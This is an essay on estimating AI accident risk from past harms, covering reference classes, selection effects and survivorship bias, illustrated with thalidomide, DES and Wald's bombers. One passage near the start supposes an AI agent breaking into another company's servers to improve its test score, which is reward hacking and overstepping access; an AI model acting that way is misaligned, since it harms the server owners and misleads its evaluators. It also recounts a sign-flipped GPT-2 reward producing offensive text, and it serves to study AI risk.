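# Selection effects and reference classes in estimating AI accident risk from historical harms

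## How past harms become an estimate of AI accident risk

Estimating AI accident risk from historical harms means using how often earlier technologies, treatments and social programs unintentionally hurt people as a guide to how often AI will. Writers on AI policy often cite such precedents, both to support concerns about AI and to dismiss them. Some point to drugs and chemicals that were introduced in good faith but injured people, such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects. Others point to old alarms that now look foolish. The investor Marc Andreessen has compared resistance to AI with Britain's nineteenth-century "red flag" laws, which required a man with a flag to walk ahead of any self-propelled vehicle. Crooked Timber's blog post *The red flag (not that one)* (2026) replies that in 1934, three years after Britain scrapped its speed limits, cars killed more than 7,000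 people, about 70 percent of them pedestrians and cyclists.

An AI accident is harm from an AI system that neither its developer nor its user intended. This excludes deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a chatbot to write malware. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an early version of the definition, describing accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that poor design can produce. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a narrower definition. It separates accidents from misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people wanted, and limits the term to failures such as coding errors and inadequate testing. The wider definition counts more accidents because it includes harm from misalignment that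 no person intended. For example, an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers to improve its score on a test has caused an accident under the wider definition but not the narrower one. Neither definition settles who is to blame for an accident.

Iatrogenic harm is harm from an intervention meant to help. The word, from the Greek for physician, first described injuries that doctors caused by treating people, and writers now apply it to social programs as well. The record of such harms includes only the cases that people noticed, wrote down and remembered, which are fewer than the cases that occurred.

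*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a 1936 paper by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, is the classic account of why deliberate action so often has results that the actor did not foresee. Merton attributed these results partly to ignorance and partly to error, including the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again in new circumstances. He also described people who want the intended result so badly that they do not look at the others, people whose basic values rule out considering further consequences, and predictions that change the behavior they predict.

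Merton warned against equating unanticipated consequences with undesirable ones, since people may welcome a consequence that nobody foresaw. Evidence that interventions usually surprise their makers therefore does not show that they usually cause harm. A harm can also be anticipated but unintended, as when a drug company expects a side effect that it does not intend. Anyone counting past cases faces two difficulties that Merton identified. They must decide whether the action caused the consequence, and they must establish what the actor was trying to do, which is hard when people redescribe their purposes afterwards.

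### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument from precedent runs:

1. A share *r* of past interventions of kind *K* caused serious unintended harm.
2. AI deployments resemble interventions of kind *K* in the ways that matter.
3. So about a share *r* of AI deployments will cause serious unintended harm.

*K* is the reference class, the set of past cases in which the frequency of an outcome is used as its probability in a new case. The share *r* is the base rate. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of car insurance. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city, and narrows the group further if it knows the driver's age or type of car.

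There are decent reasons to start a forecast from past cases. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) cites Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argued in 1993 that a forecast based on comparable past cases (the "outside view") is much more likely to be realistic than one based on the details of the case at hand, if people apply both methods with equal skill. He also cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, who write that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust. Freitas-Groff wants base rates to be only the starting point for discussion about AI.

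Much writing that argues from precedent doesn't estimate *r*. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) identifies shared mechanisms that preceded the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argues that the organizations building AI face the same ones. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and Geiger, 2026) also draws lessons for AI from past disasters, including the need to trace requirements and responsibilities. Such work can show that a mechanism exists and that an organization can comply fully with its safety procedures and still produce a catastrophe, but not how often that happens, because estimating a frequency also requires a count of the organizations that had the same mechanisms and no catastrophe. A reader who concludes that AI developers will *probably* have a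 disaster is relying on premise 1, which this work doesn't establish.

Premise 1 can fail because the record is not a fair sample of what happened. With harms, a case's chance of entering the record usually depends on how the case turned out, which is called a selection effect. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports of AI harms), reports that sampling bias also heavily affects that database's statistics.

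Hindsight can distort premise 1 in a less obvious way. Suppose *K* is "interventions whose makers ignored warning signs". After a harm, signs that looked like noise at the time seem obvious. People rarely search the records of successful interventions for ignored warnings, so *K* ends up containing mostly disasters and *r* comes out high, even though the makers of the successful interventions may have ignored just as many signs.

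Premise 2 depends on the choice of *K*. Any AI system belongs to many classes at once, each with its own base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The resemblance to any one class also tends to be partial. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) bases the popular comparison with nuclear technology on consequences rather than physics, since both technologies can fail catastrophically and irreversibly. But fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while an AI model spreads easily once someone releases its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, found that the articles often discuss these differences openly, and it describes nuclear history as a useful source of cautionary lessons as well as policy templates. That seems reasonable for lessons, but estimating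 a rate requires a closer resemblance, because every difference that affects how often things go wrong also affects *r*.

The error from relying on past cases that only loosely resemble the one being estimated varies by domain. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes past experience as a highly reliable guide for coin tosses. Estimates for car accidents might vary by 20 percent with the choice of past data, which insurers can tolerate. The right reference class is even less clear for geopolitical events, and the essay argues that no usable class exists for human extinction from AI. Ordinary AI accidents presumably fall between these extremes, since some have already happened.

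### Four choices behind any rate

Even with a fair record and a close comparison, *r* depends on which population the analyst counts, what they count as harm, what unit they divide by, and how long they follow each case.

Choosing a reference class includes choosing a period. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) reports that about one in 25,000 departures in the United States and Canada ended in a fatal crash in 1959, and puts the odds of a fatal accident in the United States or the EU in recent years at 1 in 29 million. The regions do not quite match, but the gap is more than a thousandfold. Using aviation as a reference class for AI could therefore give either figure, and the aviation data cannot settle which is right. Someone who thinks that AI is where flying was in 1959 will pick the higher rate, and someone who thinks that AI developers can borrow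 sixty years of safety engineering will lean toward the lower one.

The definition of harm can also change the rate. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 catastrophes since 1500, or about 2 percent per year, if a catastrophe is an event that kills 1 percent of the world's population within a decade. If the threshold is 10 percent of the population, the rate drops to 0.2 percent per year. That is about one event in five centuries, which is very little evidence for estimating a rate.

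For AI, the difficult distinction is often between a harm and a near miss. Grey and Segerie report that the AI Incident Database holds over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm *or nearly did*. They also describe an episode at OpenAI in which a programming error reversed the sign of the reward while researchers were training a version of GPT-2, an early language model. Training then pushed the model toward the most offensive text it could write, and the researchers, who were asleep, noticed only when the run had finished. The episode is a good precedent for how AI development goes wrong, but it adds nothing to a count of harms to the public unless the fault had effects outside the laboratory.

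A risk estimate depends on the unit used to count. Suppose 1,000 AI products are each used a million times a year, and in one year 20 of them cause one serious harm each. The rate is 2 percent per product, or 1 in 50 million per use, and the yearly total is 20 harms. A company, a regulator and an individual user could each reasonably care about a different one of these figures. Premise 3 is about "AI deployments", so it has no definite meaning until someone specifies whether a deployment is a model, a product built on it or a single session.

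Annual deaths on British roads fell from more than 7,000 in 1934 to fewer than 2,000 now, a drop of a little over 70 percent. Crooked Timber puts the fall per kilometer travelled at around 99 percent. In Australia since 1970, the corresponding figures are two-thirds and 90 percent. The total fell less than the rate because people now drive much farther overall. Something similar could easily happen with AI. If use grows thirtyfold while accidents per use fall by 90 percent, the total number of accidents triples.

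The estimate also depends on the length of the follow-up period. Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, would have passed any safety review that looked only at their first ten years. To account for this, Freitas-Groff computes separate figures for ten years, fifty years and an invention's whole life, and notes that the figures for longer periods will generally be higher. For the hypothetical products above, a constant 2 percent yearly chance becomes about 9.6 percent over five years (1 − 0.98⁵). Long follow-up is harder for AI because developers replace their models quickly, so a product may be gone before its harm appears.

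These choices compound, as in Freitas-Groff's product-defects class, which pools recalls of cars and car parts, drugs withdrawn or found to have a safety issue after reaching the market, meat recalls measured by weight, and the American standard for acceptable cancer risk. His rates run from about 2 in 10 billion to 58.5 percent. The average also depends on which mean is used, since his weighted arithmetic mean is 2.29 percent and his weighted geometric mean is 0.0645 percent, about 35 times lower. He says that deciding what counts as a catastrophe in this class takes delicate judgment.

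### Whether precedents overstate or understate the risk

People who accept the general method still disagree about whether it overestimates or underestimates the risk. The two claims are less contradictory than they sound, because they concern different errors that can both occur in the same estimate.

On one view, precedents overstate AI accident risk. Interventions become precedents because they failed, so comparable ones that worked are left out. Old accident rates also predate the reforms that followed the accidents. British road deaths, for example, fell by more than 10 percent in the first year after the government reintroduced and enforced a speed limit in towns. AI developers also start with courts, engineering methods and regulatory experience that earlier industries had to build from nothing, and they may have time to use them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment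 Institute essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, with people and organizations mainly in control. If they are right, many accidents should show up while they are still small enough to correct.

On the other view, precedents understate AI accident risk. The record leaves out harms that nobody reported or traced to their cause. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, finds important limits even in the EU's reporting duty. Its examples of the danger are a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. Common reference classes are also unusually well regulated. Drug companies must test products before selling them and face heavy liability for mistakes, while Grey and Segerie found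 approval processes minimal or nonexistent for most AI applications in 2025. A base rate from approved drugs therefore covers only products that passed screening, which most AI products have not undergone. AI systems also increasingly act on their own, and Amodei and colleagues warned a decade ago that systems with direct control over the world can cause harm that people may not be able to correct.

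The journalist Derek Thompson goes further and argues that AI differs fundamentally from earlier technologies, because its capabilities emerge in ways that even its developers do not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan respond in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* with the history of computer security. Worms did billions of dollars of damage, and defenders coped through patches, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. This exchange is mainly about misuse, so it bears on accidents only indirectly. But Thompson's position, taken strictly, implies that past harms give no estimate of AI accident risk, high or low, because if AI resembles no earlier technology in the ways that matter, premise 2 is false for every choice of *K*.

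## Why a record of famous disasters overstates the rate of harm

The argument from precedent needs a rate of harm, and the quickest way to estimate one is to recall past interventions and count how many went wrong. This estimate will be too high if people remember harmful interventions more readily than harmless ones. Statisticians call this "selection on the outcome". For example, a drug that injures people leads to lawsuits, official inquiries, newspaper investigations and books, while one that does roughly what its maker promised leaves few records other than sales figures.

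### Thalidomide and the other drugs of the 1950s

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. Doctors thought it unusually safe, because even a large overdose rarely killed anyone, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In November 1961 the Hamburg pediatrician Widukind Lenz linked the drug to a rise in the number of babies born with shortened or missing limbs, and the company withdrew it in West Germany later that month. By most estimates, the drug injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died in infancy.

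Later events kept the case in public view for two decades. A criminal trial of company staff opened in West Germany in 1968 and ended in 1970 without a verdict, after the company agreed to pay compensation. In Britain, the *Sunday Times* campaigned for the families and fought a ban on one of its articles as far as the European Court of Human Rights. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, the Food and Drug Administration reviewer who had refused to approve the drug, became a national figure, and Congress tightened the drug laws in 1962. These events left court files, newspaper archives and legislative history for anyone who wants to write about thalidomide today.

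American companies alone introduced dozens of new drugs a year in the late 1950s. One was chlorothiazide, which doctors prescribed for high blood pressure from 1958. French doctors began using metformin, now a standard treatment for diabetes, at about the same time. Although both drugs have side effects, they are examples of a new technology that turned out fine. Medical historians know them well, but nobody cites them in arguments about AI. Many other drugs from those years are known only to specialists. Even thalidomide's later success gets little attention, although doctors now use it against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow.

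### Correcting for a lopsided record

If the size of the distortion were known, correcting for it would be easy. Suppose that *N* interventions took place and that a share *h* of them caused serious harm. A harmful intervention enters the record with probability *a*, and a harmless one with probability *b*. The record will then hold about *N* × *h* × *a* harmful cases and *N* × (1 − *h*) × *b* harmless ones. Dividing the harmful cases by the harmless ones gives the odds of harm in the record:

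odds in the record = *h*/(1 − *h*) × *a*/*b*

Since *h*/(1 − *h*) is the true odds of harm, rearranging gives the correction:

true odds of harm = odds in the record × *b*/*a*

To turn odds back into a rate, divide them by one plus the odds.

A hypothetical list of 40 famous interventions includes 30 that did serious harm. The naive rate of harm is 75 percent, and the odds in the record are 30 to 10, or 3. If harmful interventions are 100 times as likely as harmless ones to become famous, the true odds are 0.03 and the true rate is about 3 percent. If they are only 10 times as likely, the true odds are 0.3 and the true rate is about 23 percent.

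We cannot tell from the list which of these rates is right, because histories with very different rates of harm could produce the same list. In each of two imaginary histories, 60 interventions did harm and half of them became famous, which accounts for the 30 harmful cases. The first history also had 2,000 harmless interventions, of which 1 in 200 became famous. The second had only 200, of which 1 in 20 became famous. Both histories therefore add 10 harmless cases, for a total of 40 famous cases. The true rate of harm is about 3% (60 out of 2,060) in the first history and about 23% (60 out of 260) in the second.

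A longer list would not help either. If 300 of 400 famous cases were harmful, the odds would still be 3 to 1. The extra cases would reduce sampling error, but that is the smaller problem. For 30 harmful cases out of 40, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 86 percent. If *a*/*b* is 100, that interval corresponds to a true rate of between 1.5 and 6 percent. This range is much narrower than the range of 3 to 23 percent that comes from not knowing *a*/*b*.

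The ratio also depends on what counts as harm. Drugs that injure thousands of children nearly always become famous, while drugs that cause a few extra cases of liver trouble usually don't, so *a* is higher if the analyst counts only large disasters. The formula also doesn't work for a record that contains only harms and near misses, such as the AI Incident Database. The odds of harm in such a record are infinite or close to it, so the analyst has to find the number of harmless cases elsewhere.

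The same correction applies when people use history to dismiss concerns about AI. Britain's red flag law is famous partly because it now looks silly. If people retell silly alarms more readily than warnings that proved sound, a list of famous alarms will overstate how often alarms are silly.

### Evidence on the size of the ratio

Researchers rarely measure *a*/*b*, because estimating *b* requires counting harmless interventions that nobody wrote about. The closest evidence is about deaths, where researchers can compare newspaper coverage with the full count in official statistics.

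In the classic study, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues took 41 causes of death with known US rates. They counted the deaths from each cause reported in the *Eugene Register-Guard*, a daily newspaper in Oregon, in every other month of 1975. Nineteen causes never appeared, including diabetes, breast cancer and tuberculosis. The newspaper reported 278 homicides, 36 deaths from tornadoes and 29 from suicide, although suicide killed about 270 times as many Americans as tornadoes did.

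Dividing these counts by the national death rates shows how much more likely the paper was to report some deaths than others. A homicide was about 12 times as likely as a suicide to be reported, and about 230 times as likely as a death from disease. An accidental death was about 100 times as likely to be reported as a death from disease. These figures are rough because the counts come from one local paper, the death rates are national, and some of the counts are small.

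Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) makes a similar comparison for the United States in 2023. It compares deaths from 15 causes, which accounted for 76 percent of all deaths, with coverage of those causes by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of these deaths and received 7 percent of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together received more than half of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, it was over 18,000 times. The three outlets differed little, despite their different politics.

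The Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* describes C. Isch's analysis of 823,406 articles from major American outlets between 1999 and 2020. Isch found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism.

The table applies each of these ratios to the imaginary list of 40 famous interventions, as if it were *a*/*b*.

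| Deaths compared | Source | Coverage ratio per death | True rate of harm if *a*/*b* had this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide and suicide, 1975 | Lichtenstein and colleagues | about 12 | 19% |
| Accidents and disease, 1975 | Lichtenstein and colleagues | about 100 | 3% |
| Homicide and disease, 1975 | Lichtenstein and colleagues | about 230 | 1.3% |
| Homicide and heart disease, 2023 | Our World in Data | about 450 | 0.7% |
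| Terrorism and heart disease, 1999–2020 | Annenberg School for Communication | about 11,600 | 0.03% |

These ratios each compare one kind of death with another, whereas *a*/*b* compares harm with no harm, so none of them is *a*/*b* itself. The two newer studies also count articles, but a hundred articles about one murder add only one case to the record. The 1975 figures count reported deaths, so they come closer to the chance that a case enters the record at all.

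The terrorism figures are probably the least useful because the searches also picked up articles on terrorism in conflicts, as Acisu (2025) explains in *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, a separate account of the method behind the 2023 comparison. An article about an attack abroad could therefore count as coverage, while the death figures were for the United States only. The general pattern does not depend on the choice of outlets, since the same searches on more than 200 American news sources gave similar results.

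The searches Acisu describes counted an article only if it mentioned a cause of death several times. Excluding single mentions often removed half the articles or more. The drop was even larger for thinly covered causes such as stroke and Alzheimer's disease, mostly because obituaries name a cause of death without discussing it. This choice matters for any attempt to count forgotten cases, because successful interventions are probably also mentioned in passing, in texts about something else.

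*a*/*b* is probably large for interventions too. Our World in Data suggests that deaths from heart disease get little coverage because nearly 2,000 Americans die of it every day, so the headline would be the same each day. A chemical that harms nobody is even less newsworthy because there is no event to report. But a few successes, such as the polio vaccine, are as famous as any disaster, and a specialist compiling a list of cases will know of more successes than a newspaper reader does. A ratio between 10 and a few hundred seems a reasonable guess for lists of famous cases. For the list of 40, this range gives a true rate from 23 percent down to about 1 percent.

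### From the record to people's estimates

Most people who argue from precedent rely on the examples that come to mind, not on a written list. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of instances. This often works, because common things are usually easier to recall, but other influences on memory distort the estimate.

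Lichtenstein and colleagues found what looked like this effect. They asked 111 students which cause of death was more likely in each of 106 pairs. Stroke killed 85 percent more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20 percent of the students chose stroke. When other students estimated the number of deaths from each cause, they tended to give higher estimates for the causes that the newspaper reported most often than for other causes that were about as common. People's judgments did not improve when they were told about such biases and asked to avoid them.

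Later evidence casts doubt on part of this finding. Pachur (*The perception of dramatic risks*, 2024) reanalyzed the 1978 data together with two later studies from Germany and Switzerland that used largely the same causes of death. Media coverage favored dramatic causes in all three. But people overestimated dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones only in the 1978 data, and the three studies together gave moderate evidence that no such tendency exists. People's estimates followed the deaths they knew of among family, friends and acquaintances much more closely than they followed media coverage.

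So people's estimates of what kills them may be more accurate than newspaper coverage, but it is less clear that this helps with AI. Nearly everyone knows somebody who has had heart disease, but few people have personal experience of a representative set of new chemicals or social programs. When people are asked how often such things go wrong, they have little to draw on except the famous cases.

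### Drawing cases at random

One remedy is to list the cases before looking at their outcomes, then sample them at random. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) did this in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* for a different question, whether Europe or the United States regulates risks more strictly. Earlier studies of that question had mostly compared a few prominent cases, such as genetically modified food.

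The researchers collected 403 lists of risks from 252 sources and merged the entries into 2,878 distinct risks. They drew 100 of these at random and scored each one for every year from 1970 to 2004, giving +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter and 0 for a tie. The average over all 100 risks was close to zero, with no statistically significant difference. There was some sign of a small shift toward stricter European rules after about 1990, but by 2004 Europe's average lead was less than 0.1.

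Drawing on prominent cases, the political scientist David Vogel had instead argued that the United States was the stricter regulator until about 1990 and that the two sides then changed places. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013), a reply by the researchers behind the random sample, reports that only 5 of their 100 risks followed this "flip-flop" pattern. Vogel's defense was that he had deliberately studied important risks caused by business. Among the roughly 80 business-caused risks in the sample, however, the share was still only 6 percent. The researchers were defending their own book and describe this check as preliminary, but the gap is too wide for small coding errors to explain.

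Random sampling does not remove every selection effect. Hammitt and colleagues acknowledge that the list they sampled from was not a random sample of all risks. It came mainly from academic studies of how people perceive risk, so it includes only things that somebody had thought worth worrying about. A rate of harm calculated from such a list would probably still be too high, though less so than one based on famous cases. Hammitt and colleagues also found no information on regulation for 12 of the 100 risks and scored them as ties, which biases the result toward finding no difference.

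A sample of 100 is also too small to measure rare harms. If 3 percent of interventions cause serious harm, a random sample of 100 has about a 5 percent chance of containing no harmful cases. If the true rate is 0.3 percent, that chance is 74 percent. And since every case counts equally, the sample can miss the rare disasters that cause most of the total harm. Vogel's point about importance therefore applies more strongly to accidents than it did to regulation.

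The amount of work involved may explain why so few people do this. Compiling and organizing the list took one full-time researcher and six part-time assistants about a year, and categorizing the risks and scoring the sample took two more people another year. The equivalent for AI accidents would be to register AI systems when they are released and follow a random sample over time. Drug regulators already keep similar lists of the drugs they approve, whether or not anything later goes wrong.

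### Cases chosen to teach

People who cite famous disasters can object that they meant to show how a harm can happen, not to measure a rate. In the thalidomide case, researchers tested a drug for one kind of danger, doctors gave it to patients whom the tests had not covered, and the injuries took months to appear. For the purpose of showing this, it doesn't matter how many other drugs were harmless.

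This is a fair defense of much writing about past accidents, as long as the writer doesn't call such failures typical. Wiener and colleagues, who strongly criticize generalizing from prominent cases, accept that case studies are usually reliable about the cases themselves. Their book and Vogel's generally agreed on the risks both covered, except mad cow disease. A single well-documented disaster is also enough to refute the claim that good intentions and expert approval rule out serious harm.

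The defense is weaker when the writer claims to have found what causes disasters. Suppose 80 percent of companies rush their products to market and rushing has no effect on safety. About 24 of 30 famous disasters will then involve a company that rushed. A writer who studies only those 30 will find rushing in most of them and will naturally take it for a cause. Someone can discover the mistake only by checking how many companies with safe products also rushed.

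Vogel's explanation of the flip-flop may be a real example. He proposed, among other causes, that American regulators became less strict after 1990 because they had begun to weigh the costs of new rules against their benefits. Wiener and colleagues argue that the United States adopted this practice at least a decade before the supposed change, and that the European Union adopted it too, from 2001. If they are right, the prominent cases suggested both a trend that was mostly absent in other cases and a cause that does not fit the dates.

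## Survivorship bias and harms that go unrecorded

Famous disasters can make interventions look more dangerous than they are, but historical records can also make them look safer, because some failures disappear before anyone counts them. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed a filter. For example, a survey of the drugs that doctors now prescribe for morning sickness would not include thalidomide, because doctors stopped prescribing it for that once they knew of the harm. Someone who judged new drugs by that survey would underestimate their risk. In the extreme case of human extinction, nobody would be left to record the harm.

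Survivorship bias takes harmful cases out of the record, so the estimated rate of harm is too low. Selection on the outcome, by contrast, makes disasters famous. Both can affect the same drug. For example, thalidomide appears on nearly every list of drug disasters, but no list of current treatments for morning sickness includes it.

### Wald's bombers

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. According to Plus, an online mathematics magazine, analysts found that returning bombers were damaged mostly on the wings and tail, and concluded that these parts needed reinforcing. The mathematician Abraham Wald pointed out that they had examined only the planes that came back. Planes hit elsewhere had presumably crashed, so the armor belonged where the returning planes had no holes.

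Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, finds little evidence for the more dramatic parts of this story. Wald's wartime memoranda don't recommend where to put armor, and only one of the eight deals with different parts of a plane. But W. Allen Wallis, who directed Wald's research group at Columbia University, later confirmed the central point, writing that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits and that Wald had reasoned from the missing planes.

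Casselman works through an example in which 400 planes leave on a mission and 380 return. Of the 380, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. The returning planes have 102 hits between them, none of which brought a plane down, so anyone looking only at these planes might think hits were harmless.

Wald's simplest method treats enemy fire as the cause of all 20 losses and gives a plane the same chance *q* of surviving each hit. Since 320 planes escaped undamaged, the other 80 must all have been under fire and taken at least one hit. This gives the equation:

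32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80

Each term estimates how many planes would have returned with that number of hits if hits did no damage. The solution is *q* ≈ 0.85, so each hit has about a 15 percent chance of bringing a plane down. On these figures, about 12 of the 20 lost planes went down on their first hit.

Wald could estimate what had happened to the missing planes because he knew that 400 had taken off. People who argue from the history of technology rarely know the equivalent total.

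### The argument from overestimation

Survivorship bias is the main objection to a common argument against worrying about AI. In a 2023 debate on AI, the computer scientist Yann LeCun listed old fears about new technologies. He said that Socrates expected writing to ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press because it would lose control of doctrine, and that people once thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometers per hour. Marc Andreessen made a similar point that year about fire, which features in ancient myths as a danger but became a foundation of civilization. Their argument is roughly:

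1. People usually overestimate the risks of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. So people are probably overestimating the risks of AI.

The objection is that the examples include only technologies that turned out to be safe. Anyone who feared a technology that proved safe overestimated its risk, so such examples would support premise 1 no matter how often other warnings proved right. Passenger airships, some pesticides and some food additives turned out to be dangerous, but the list leaves out the people who warned about them. The examples therefore support only a weaker premise, that people overestimate the risks of technologies that turn out to be safe. Applying that premise to AI requires first assuming that AI will turn out to be safe.

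This objection doesn't show that premise 1 is false. Testing the premise would require a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, and a count of how many proved sound. A list of dangerous technologies would be no better as evidence, since it would seem to show that people usually underestimate risk.

Some of LeCun's examples also may not have been false alarms. The Church did lose control of doctrine after printing spread, partly because of pamphlets by Martin Luther and other reformers. Most people today welcome the result, but the prediction was fairly accurate.

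Defenders of the argument can reply that many technologies did not start out safe. Engine fires have burned every type of vehicle, and engineers responded with firewalls and fire-suppression systems. On this view, the list of safe technologies reflects a process that usually works, in which people build something, see how it fails and fix it. AI developers could do the same.

I find this more persuasive than the original argument, but it supports a different conclusion. If it is right, AI will become safe after a series of accidents, which is no reason to expect few accidents in the meantime. The process also doesn't always succeed. Airlines gave up on passenger airships after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. Engineers can only fix a fault if somebody notices the harm and traces it to the cause, which is much easier for an engine fire than for many other harms.

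### DES and the twenty-year delay

The British chemist Charles Dodds and his colleagues first made diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic estrogen, in 1938, and American doctors prescribed it widely from 1947 to prevent miscarriage. *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment* (Herbst, 2015) reports that the first examinations of newborns found nothing abnormal. According to *The DES story*, by Ibarreta and Swan, Dodds wrote as late as 1965 that people should be thankful DES had proved so non-toxic. Anyone sorting drugs into successes and disasters that year could reasonably have called DES a success.

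In the late 1960s, Herbst and other doctors in Boston saw eight young women with a vaginal cancer that was rare even in older women. They compared these patients with 32 similar women without the cancer. The mothers of seven of the eight patients had taken DES during pregnancy, while none of the other 32 mothers had. The Food and Drug Administration advised against using DES in pregnancy in November 1971, seven months after the study appeared.

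This discovery depended partly on luck. The cancer affected only about 1 in 1,000 daughters of women who took the drug. Ibarreta and Swan think doctors might well have missed the connection if the first patients had gone to different hospitals. Many of them went to the same one because early research on DES had taken place in Boston, where doctors had prescribed it heavily.

DES also caused much more common harms, which doctors identified only after the cancer prompted them to look. In a study that followed 4,653 exposed women and 1,927 unexposed women, 33.3 percent of the exposed women had experienced infertility by age 45, compared with 15.5 percent of the others. That is about 18 extra cases per 100 women, or roughly 180 times the number of cancers. But the relative increase was much smaller for infertility than for the cancer. Hoover (2011) gives a hazard ratio, which compares the rates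 at which two groups develop a condition, of 2.37 for infertility and 39 for the cancer.

The relative increase matters because doctors more easily notice a harm that is otherwise rare. Infertility has many causes, so a woman who could not conceive had little reason to suspect a pill her mother took decades earlier. Ibarreta and Swan doubt that anyone would have identified the wider reproductive harms without the cancer. An AI chatbot that gave slightly worse medical advice than its users would have found elsewhere could cause harm that is similarly hard to notice. Many more people might make bad decisions, but no single decision would show that the chatbot was responsible.

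Poor comparisons hid the harm too. The Boston researchers Olive and George Smith promoted DES on the basis of trials without a control group, so they could not tell how many pregnancies would have succeeded without it. Social programs face the same problem. Researchers found harm from the Cambridge-Somerville program for boys only because its founders had set up a comparison group.

But a comparison group is no help if nobody analyzes the data properly. In 1953, a randomized trial led by William Dieckmann at the University of Chicago found that DES did not prevent miscarriage. Doctors kept prescribing it, and UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* reports that the National Academy of Sciences still rated it "possibly effective" ten years later. When other researchers reanalyzed Dieckmann's data in 1978, they found that DES had increased the risk of the problems it was supposed to prevent. Their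 methods had been available in 1953, so the harm could have been detected 25 years earlier.

Recognizing the harm in one country didn't end it elsewhere. Some European countries took up to 12 years longer than the United States to stop using DES in pregnancy, and doctors in Mexico, Uganda and Poland still prescribed it in the early 1990s. *Calls Grow For A Public Inquiry Into DES Scandal* (Almond and Patel, 2026) reports that Britain's drug regulator now admits officials never sent the warning letters doctors were supposed to have received in 1973. Almond and Patel are personal injury lawyers, so they have an interest in the case.

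Even the number of women who took DES is uncertain. Herbst cites an estimate of 2 to 4 million pregnant women in the United States, while Ibarreta and Swan cite one of 4.8 million. For Britain, Ibarreta and Swan give a 1974 estimate of 7,000 to 8,000 pregnancies. According to The Independent's *Victims of cancer-linked pregnancy drug to demand public inquiry into ‘silent scandal’*, campaigners estimate that about 300,000 British women were prescribed DES. Part of the gap may come from women who took the drug outside pregnancy, for example to suppress breast milk. Without a reliable denominator, researchers can't turn a count of injuries into a rate.

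### Unreported reactions and unpublished results

With DES, nobody knew there was anything to report, but many harms go unrecorded even when doctors or researchers have seen them. Drug regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects voluntarily. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these reports with reactions found through intensive data collection. In the median study, 94 percent of the reactions had never reached the reporting system. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85 percent.

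These figures are old, but under-reporting persists. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* still describes it as a major limitation of voluntary reporting systems (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023).

Clinical trials record harms more systematically, but journal articles often leave them out. In *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (2016), Golder, Loke and colleagues reviewed studies that compared published articles with unpublished documents, such as company reports and registry entries, from the same trials. A median of 46 percent of the published versions included information on adverse events, compared with 95 percent of the unpublished ones. Someone who read only the published versions would have missed a median of 64 percent of the adverse events, with a range of 43 to 100 percent across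 the reviewed studies.

Journal articles also report serious harms less completely than trial registries do. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared registry entries and journal articles for 202 trials. The registry entries listed all serious adverse events for each treatment group in 99 percent of trials, while the articles did so in 63 percent. Treatments that seem gentle may get even less scrutiny. *Harms of massage in persons with cancer or receiving treatment for cancer* found that 34 of the 63 studies of massage as a treatment reported nothing about adverse events.

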